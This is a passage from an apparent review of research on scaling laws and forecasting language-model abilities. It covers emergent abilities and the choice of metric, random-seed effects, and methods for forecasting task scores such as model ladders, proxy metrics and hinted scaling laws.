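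Comparisons with AdamW matter more to developers. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports almost the same compute exponent, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon. Muon reached a given loss with about a third less compute than AdamW, which is a difference in the coefficient. But the fits did not include a term for irreducible loss, and leaving a large constant in the loss flattens every curve and can hide differences between them.

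Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did include an irreducible loss, and their exponents differ:

| Optimizer | Size exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 |
| Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 |

The irreducible losses in the last column give reason to distrust the exponents in the other two. Irreducible loss should depend on the text, not on the optimizer, and if the fit gets it wrong for at least one optimizer, the exponents have probably shifted to compensate. Wen and colleagues note that their formulas predict a higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses differ by about 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit.

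A better optimizer that changes only the power law's coefficient saves the same share of compute at every scale. If it changes the exponent, its advantage grows with scale and a forecast made with the old optimizer gets steadily worse, but developers cannot look up the new exponent in a table.

A fitted exponent summarizes measurements of the whole system, whereas Cagnetta's γ and β are more like nuclear cross-sections. These two numbers describe the text, and they can be used to calculate the loss curve of a model that nobody has trained yet. If they work at the scale of today's largest models, they will be the first component measurements for scaling laws.

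### Laws without a mechanism

Nobody has settled why scaling laws hold, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss them. Boyle's law, which Robert Boyle published in 1662, states that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. People used it for about two centuries before James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed the theory of moving molecules that explains it. The physicists at Los Alamos also lacked a complete theory of cross-sections, so they measured the fission cross-section instead of deriving it.

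This is a good defence of forecasts close to the measured range, but a poor one of forecasts far outside it. Marin forecast its losses to within 1 per cent without a theory of the exponents. At room temperature and a few atmospheres, carbon dioxide follows Boyle's law closely. The law predicts that at 60 atmospheres the gas will take up one sixtieth of its volume at one atmosphere, but by then it has turned into a liquid and takes up about one four-hundredth. This failure cannot be predicted from the formula itself. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals explained such changes by taking account of the size of molecules and the attraction between them.

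Physicists did not need a theory of the fission cross-section because they could measure it at the relevant energies. They had no measurement for nitrogen at billions of degrees, so they used the size of the nuclei to set an upper limit on the cross-section. A scaling forecast is always about a model that does not exist yet, and the further it extrapolates, the more it needs a similar theoretical argument.

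The theories suggest different places where the curve might bend. Liu, Liu and Gore expect the number of layers to become an important limit above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data may have extra dimensions so thin that only very large models can use them. In the Wikipedia text, connections between tokens weaken with distance at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so by Cagnetta's reasoning the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use connections longer than that.

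Liu and Gore think that such a change has already happened. They accept exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 for early training, when the model's predictions are still vague, but argue that the curve later steepens to one third. Someone who fitted only the early part, with an exponent of 0.16, would expect a thousandfold increase in data to leave 33 per cent of the reducible loss. With an exponent of one third, only 10 per cent would remain. The model would predict text much better than forecast, and for anyone using the forecast to put an upper bound on what a model might do, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it.

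## Experiments on emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which scores on a task stayed near zero or at the level of guessing as models grew, then rose sharply. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

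"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives eight main examples from five model families. One test covered addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times that much compute did much better.

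Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead about whether a larger model will do better. On a test called Word in Context, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

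The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is trained. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. A limit on model size would therefore not reliably prevent an ability from appearing. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities.

They also measured the models' loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would jump.

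### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the way researchers score the answers produces many of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

whole-answer accuracy = p^L

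For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.0008 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

If a series of models improved steadily from one model to the next, counting wrong tokens would show gradual progress, while counting only perfect answers would show almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

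Small test sets make the leap look sharper. A model that gets 70 per cent of tokens right produces about eight perfect answers in 10,000. On a test of 100 questions, it would have a 92 per cent chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, which affects any attempt to calculate whole-answer accuracy from per-token accuracy, or the reverse. If a model gets 95 answers in 100 completely right and every token of the other five wrong, its per-token and whole-answer accuracy are both 0.95, whereas the table gives a whole-answer accuracy of 0.36.

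### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more perfect answers than chance would give. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

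This is good evidence about arithmetic, but four models are very few for judging the shape of a curve. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and the experiment could not show what happened between those sizes.

Next they examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps reflected changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric, but at most five of the 39 metrics showed any. In a list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit. That share would mean less if most of the tasks used those two metrics. On several tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

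They also point out that BIG-Bench's 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give up to 88,000 combinations, some of which would appear to show a jump by chance.

Finally, they produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. But when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a suitable cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They also tested networks that recognise handwritten characters, and produced similar jumps when they gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

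The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The paper explicitly allows that some emergent abilities may be real. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in performance that a smooth metric would not remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long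 time scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of mathematical word problems, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Their agreement on 2.2 is striking, although they are two pairs of closely related tests rather than four independent ones.

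Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. On a question with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75, a much better score, even though its answers don't depend on the question either. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models did not score below 0.75 until the loss reached the same threshold of about 2.2.

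They make the same objection to the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues used. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, so the smooth curves may mostly reflect smaller models learning to spread probability more evenly across the possible answers. The calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, but even if that assumption is wrong, a metric can improve smoothly without measuring the ability in question.

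A forecaster who knew a threshold could use a scaling law to work out which model will cross it. Besiroglu's corrected constants for the Chinchilla law can illustrate the calculation, although losses on different collections of text are not comparable. With 20 tokens per parameter, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 6 billion parameters, and an error of 1 per cent in the loss would change the compute needed by roughly a third. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models on both sides of it. They could not have calculated 2.2 from the models with higher losses, and they do not claim to know whether larger models will reveal further thresholds.

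### Runs that differ only by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the runs at many sizes split into two groups, those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed.

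As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for one abrupt change when the networks went from two layers to three. Training a single model at each size could produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which runs happened to succeed. A jump therefore often appeared at a larger size than the smallest one that could learn the task.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the runs with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The runs still formed two groups, so the split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

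The researchers could not afford to train large language models 80 times from scratch. Instead they made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, and gave each copy new random values in its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the answers also split into two groups, and the probability that a single group would produce so clear a split was below one in a thousand. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above the level of guessing every time.

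Random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model failed to answer in the required form. The MMLU experiment therefore mostly shows that chance affected whether a model learned the format, which is less interesting than whether it learned any medicine or law.

An experiment on grammar gives better evidence that the models learned different things. To turn "The dog that can't swim does bark" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A model that has learned the wrong rule, which is to move the first auxiliary verb, produces "Can't the dog that swim does bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, along with other sentences that hinted at the right one. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70 per cent on new questions. With six layers, most followed the right rule nearly every time, but some followed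 the wrong rule nearly every time.

Training loss across 80 runs formed a single smooth group, while task performance split into two groups. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same scores. One possible explanation is that they did not compare many seeds at each size and averaged scores over large sets of questions, which can hide differences in individual skills.

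Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sudden changes within single training runs. They used the open Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to notice that a sequence was repeating and give the next item. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

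The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version could do most of what the later one could. This is strong evidence that something inside the model had changed. But the models were small, each task in the main experiments was a single prompt, and a jump during one training run is not the same as a jump between model sizes.

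Better metrics cannot solve the problem that the random split creates for forecasters. A developer usually trains its largest model only once. Near the size at which an ability starts to appear, even an excellent forecast could give only the probability that this run will acquire it. If the run does not acquire the ability, that does not show that the same recipe is safe to repeat.

### Why a smooth metric is not yet a forecast

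The dispute over emergence conflates three questions: whether the underlying change is smooth, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether harm depends on the smooth quantity or on complete success at a task.

Both sides are partly right about smoothness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Even a jump in the loss itself may have a gradual change behind it. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a network whose error and loss both dropped abruptly as it learned a mathematical puzzle, although the relevant parameters had been changing more gradually.

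A smooth curve found afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Researchers who already know about a jump can try many metrics and keep one that removes it. A forecaster has to choose the metric before the large model exists, extrapolate it correctly, and then convert the result into the score that matters.

Converting per-token accuracy into whole-answer accuracy can magnify a small error. If a forecast says the next model will get 90 per cent of tokens right, and is accurate to within 3 percentage points, the model's whole-answer accuracy on a 20-token answer could be from 6 to 23 per cent, even if the token errors are independent. For many real tasks, nobody knows how many steps are involved or how the errors cluster. Barak adds that people may be unable to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. The physicists at Los Alamos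 could forecast a critical mass from smaller spheres because they knew their line would reach zero at the critical mass, but a smooth score for a language model has no known point at which the ability begins.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies to critics. He accepts that a substitute metric that changes smoothly with scale would be very significant if it predicted the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. On one task, transcribing the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a large kink. He contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from far smaller models, with abilities that nobody could predict from a model with half the compute.

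Defenders of the artefact view answer that the failures came from poor measurement, which researchers can improve. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend choosing smooth metrics in advance when the aim is to forecast, or using far more test questions if only perfect answers count. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that could refute this view. Researchers would fit the smooth measure on models below the jump, predict the model size at which the score should rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the observed result. A jump in the smooth measure itself would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

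Some forecasts made from finer measurements have worked. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a network that forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens and the scores so far. After the first fifth of a training run, its forecasts for the rest were off by an average of about 2 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve fitted to the average loss. This supports the defenders' claim that averages discard useful information. But the forecasts used scores from early in the same run, which a developer deciding whether to start a much larger run would not have.

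Researchers can sometimes forecast even a sudden change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An attention head that looks back at the previous token has to form first. The runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability, and its formation typically gave 975 steps' warning, about 15 per cent of training. The training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe recorded the predictions before the data existed, and all 15 held-out runs fell within the predicted intervals. The method works only for abilities whose internal precursor researchers already know, and nobody has shown that it works in large models.

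### When partial success is harmless

Barak compares emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on what the jump is for.

Wei makes the same point with the sum 15 + 23. The answer is 38, and a model that answers 37 is no more useful than one that is further off. Some harms also depend on complete success. If an attack on a computer network needs 20 steps in a row and fails if any one goes wrong, the damage follows the right-hand column of the table above. Improving each step from 90 to 99 per cent reliability would raise the chance of success from 12 to 82 per cent, even if the individual steps improved smoothly.

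But attackers can often try again. With a 12 per cent chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who can find and fix the failed step needs even less reliability. Harm then begins at a lower level of ability than single-attempt tests suggest.

Other harms do not require complete success. A fraudulent email with a clumsy sentence may still deceive some readers, and a slightly better one may deceive a few more. Such harm could grow as smoothly as the loss falls, although Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds.

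Anyone testing for a dangerous ability therefore has to choose a metric that fits the harm, and a score of zero under all-or-nothing scoring is only weak evidence that the next model will lack the ability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time has almost a one-in-three chance of failing all 100 independent trials. If its successor gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed in about 36 of 100 trials.

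## Studies that forecast scores on specific tasks

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast one of its abilities as well as its loss. It predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a rule that links the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, to training compute C:

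average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

OpenAI fitted the constants α and k to models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

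A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the rule works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which would have been a better test of whether the method could predict a new ability.

OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models' scores would have failed. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, a pattern called inverse scaling, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

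Most forecasters may also be unable to extrapolate reliably across a thousandfold increase in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test of a similar rule on the open Pythia models. Forecasts of the largest model's pass rate were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

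### Why a better model can lose points on multiple choice

Many tests that researchers use to compare models are multiple choice. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer argued that many sudden jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score.

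Testers usually start with the probability that the model gives to each answer option, out of everything it could write next. They then rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The model gets the point if the right option has the highest probability.

Here is an invented question with four options, in which B is a popular misconception:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
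| Probability of A, the right answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of B | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability of D | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2. But it has also learned the misconception, and it loses the point because it now gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. A scaling law for loss on the right answer would have correctly forecast the improvement in loss but missed the change in the score.

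Schaeffer and colleagues took five families of models and twelve tests, and measured how closely the result on each question followed compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. Rescaling that probability as a share of the total for the listed options reduced the figure to 40 per cent. Marking a question correct only when the right answer had the largest share weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, one of the smooth metrics in Schaeffer's earlier argument, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

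Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can make a model lose a point with no offsetting gain elsewhere. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, though nobody knows whether such forecasts would work. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several powers of ten.

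The argument explains erratic results on single questions better than it explains results on whole tests. Using the same scoring method, researchers have since forecast scores on large multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points.

### How often scores follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that pretraining loss predicts task performance. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, met that standard. On the rest, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

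Small changes of method could also reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on some common text, and there is no obvious choice. One comparison used models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the common text was C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was computer code. This is probably because models trained on web pages predict code badly. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code has probably had more training, so it does better on other things.

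Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two projects had both used. Three showed different trends in the two projects. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer options. A reading test showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

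That last case is a reason not to treat 39 per cent as a fixed property of language models. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models, more questions or a curve that allows for a jump. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and note that both projects may share biases they missed. But a forecaster with only the small models can't tell in advance which tasks will be regular.

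### Same data and same loss

Task scores would be easier to forecast from loss if the same loss corresponded to the same task performance in every model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) to find out when this holds. They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one part of the training at a time.

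Changing the model's size, the length of text it could process or the optimizer settings barely affected the curve. Even changing the basic design made little difference. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba processes text by updating a running summary of what came before. After training on about 8 billion tokens of educational web pages, a Llama model and a Mamba model of similar size both had a loss of 2.90 on that kind of text. Average loss on the right answers to five tests was 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba.

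Changing the training text mattered far more. A Llama model trained on C4 and one trained on educational pages both had an average loss of 3.58 over five collections of text. But the C4 model's average loss on the test answers was 4.78, and its loss on the MMLU exam questions was 5.33, compared with 2.24 for the other model.

Two models that learned from the same text and reached the same loss will probably do about equally well on a task, so a developer can compare two designs without running every test on both. Physicists at Los Alamos were in a similar position when they could accurately compare plutonium's cross-section with uranium-235's but had a poor value for uranium-235 itself. Someone still has to find out what a model with a given loss can do, and when a new model reaches a lower loss than any before it, no earlier model can serve as a comparison.

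A smooth fall in test loss also doesn't mean that a model has started to answer correctly. On ARC-Challenge, the Mamba models' loss on the right answers followed the expected curve, but their scores never rose above chance. Zhao and colleagues changed only the random seed and found that two models with the same loss can still differ in a particular skill.

### One step or two

Forecasters can estimate the gap between loss and score separately. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the two large ones, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much as the largest of the small models.

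They first used Hoffmann's formula to forecast a model's loss on the right answers to a test from the number of parameters and training tokens. They then converted that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models. The curve stays near the level of guessing at high losses, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near 100 per cent.

The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and off by about 4 points on average across all eight. On ARC-Challenge, both large models scored higher than forecast, by about 17 per cent of their actual scores. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for anyone trying to foresee a dangerous ability.

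The conversion from loss to score tended to be less accurate on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated a lot across its last ten checkpoints, so this fluctuation gave some warning of which forecasts would fail. Bhagia and colleagues had to use a test format that small models could handle. They compared the probabilities of the full answers, because models learn to reply with the letter of an option only at several billion parameters. People more often test large models with the letter format, but scores in that format were harder to forecast from this ladder.

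Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. Working at Apple, they forecast the score Q directly from compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Where guessing would earn some points, the score is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q), where Q is the score, and a model scores 50 per cent, then a model with ten times its compute scores 71 per cent and one with a hundred times scores 84 per cent. At low scores, the predicted score can rise slowly at first and then more steeply, so the formula can describe the S-shape with only two constants.

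One study trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a formula for task scores to the runs with less compute, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Two-step methods, which forecast the loss and then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve, had about three times the average error on the same runs. They often fit the small models better, but the conversion magnified small errors in the forecast loss.

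Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step forecast, and its average error was more than 30 points. The two results are compatible because the studies used different formulas and extrapolated over different distances. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about 200-fold in compute, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less than sevenfold and used only scores at least 5 points above guessing. Krajewski and colleagues found that their fits could be unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. A direct law is a good choice for a developer whose small models can already do the task, but it can't forecast an ability that none of those models shows.

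### Measuring more than the score

Researchers can also get more information from each small model. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses the losses on individual tokens. Its errors were on average 44 per cent smaller than those of the standard curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the run's actual future losses, which no real forecaster would have.

The network also gives a range for each score that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and the range did so 77.6 per cent of the time. Many of the other methods give a single number and no tested range. The network also held up better than the standard curves on model families it had not been trained on. The standard curves' error on those families was about four times their error on familiar training runs repeated with a new random seed.

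Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts an expert's worked solution. At each token they record, for example, whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps.

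They calculated 80 such measures for 18 reasoning models and used four difficult tests to learn how to combine them. They then used the combination to rank the models on two other tests. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking by the loss on ordinary web text gave only 0.36. The models had been trained on different text and had different further training, so the rule about equal loss did not apply to them.

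Patel and colleagues also used the measures to forecast scores later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The expert solutions in the ranking experiment came from three strong AI models and were sometimes wrong. For an ability beyond any current model, human specialists would have to write the solutions.

### The best scores a compute budget has bought

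After pretraining a model, developers usually train it further before releasing it, so that it can follow instructions, reason or specialise in a field. This can change its scores considerably. For a safety forecast, the best score anyone can get from a model matters more than the typical one.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the scores on six tests of about 7,000 models that had gone through many kinds of further training after pretraining. For each test, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve through these values. At 10^24 operations, the curves give 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

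To check whether such a curve holds for later models, they fitted it to models from one period and counted how many from the next period scored above it. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On the mathematics problems, too many newer models scored above it, and the limit kept rising as developers found ways to get better mathematics scores from the same pretraining compute.

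This curve looks more like an upper bound than the other forecasts do, but 2 per cent of models should exceed it even when it works perfectly. It describes what developers have achieved with the methods they have tried, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new method could shift it. Their checks over time covered only the range of compute used by the earlier models, so they tested whether the curve holds under new training methods but not whether it extends to larger models. A government that set a compute limit from the mathematics curve would have had to lower it repeatedly.

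They also found that pretrained models were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge, but far below it on tests of mathematics and instruction following. A forecast of a model's score straight after pretraining can therefore be accurate and still greatly understate the score developers will get from the model a few months later.

### Giving small models hints

All methods that extrapolate scores have trouble when the small models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the small models enough help to do some of the test, then calculating what the scores would be without that help.

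The researchers start with problems that have worked solutions. In one example, a shop buys 12 boxes of 6 eggs and finds 10 eggs broken. The solution is to multiply 12 by 6, which gives 72, and subtract 10. One kind of hint shows the model the beginning of the solution, such as the multiplication. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. For both kinds, the researchers can vary the hint level, H, from 0 (no help) to 1 (the full solution). The first kind always leaves out the final answer, even at H = 1.

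Next they measure every small model's score at eleven hint levels. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer, even in models that score almost nothing without help, and larger models mostly stay ahead of smaller ones. The researchers can therefore see differences between models that looked equally incapable without hints.

They then fit one formula to all these scores together. In its simplest form it is

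score = S(b1 × log10(C) + b2 × H + b3)

where S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and b1, b2 and b3 are fitted constants. The full version has six constants, three of them to allow for a minimum score and a maximum below 100 per cent. In the simple form, a longer hint and more compute both raise the sum in brackets, so a certain amount of one can replace a certain amount of the other.

Finally, they set H to zero, put in the compute of the large model, and calculate the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the sum and the full solution adds 6. The full solution then raises the sum as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. If a model trained with 10^20 operations scores 27 per cent with the full solution, it scores only about 0.1 per cent without it, which would look like zero on most tests. But the formula also implies that a model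 trained with 10^23 operations will score 27 per cent with no help.

van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the Delphi ladder, the series of models whose loss the Marin project had forecast to within 0.2 per cent. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, they forecast the score on GSM8K of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. The actual score was 25.9 per cent and the forecast was within 3 points of it. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10^22 operations hardly helped the standard curve, which was still 12 points too low.

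That forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model, given the solution, helps the small model choose each token. The smallest Delphi models were too weak to make much use of a written solution. None of those trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored more than 12 per cent when given one.

Hinting reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3 across three sets of problems, for Delphi and several families of finished models. The standard curve failed worst when fitted to scores near zero, which are consistent with almost any score for larger models. From the two smallest models in one family, it predicted that the largest would score close to 100 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The largest model actually scored 12 per cent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

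A hint serves much the same purpose as the neutron source that let physicists at Los Alamos take readings from small uranium spheres. But the physicists knew from theory how the readings had to behave at the critical mass. The hint formula rests only on the observation that help and compute have so far substituted for each other at a roughly constant rate. If large models solve problems in a way that hints don't reproduce, the forecast at H = 0 will be wrong, and the scores with hints may not reveal the error.

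Some results already suggest that the formula is only approximate. On Delphi, forecasts over long distances were much too low with one kind of written hint and much too high with the other. Averaging them worked well because the errors cancelled, as they did in the 1943 estimate of the critical mass. The more accurate forecasts with the stronger model depended on repeating training runs up to three times at each compute level, which few developers do for every model on a ladder. The mean error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with the repeated runs and 10.2 with one run per level.

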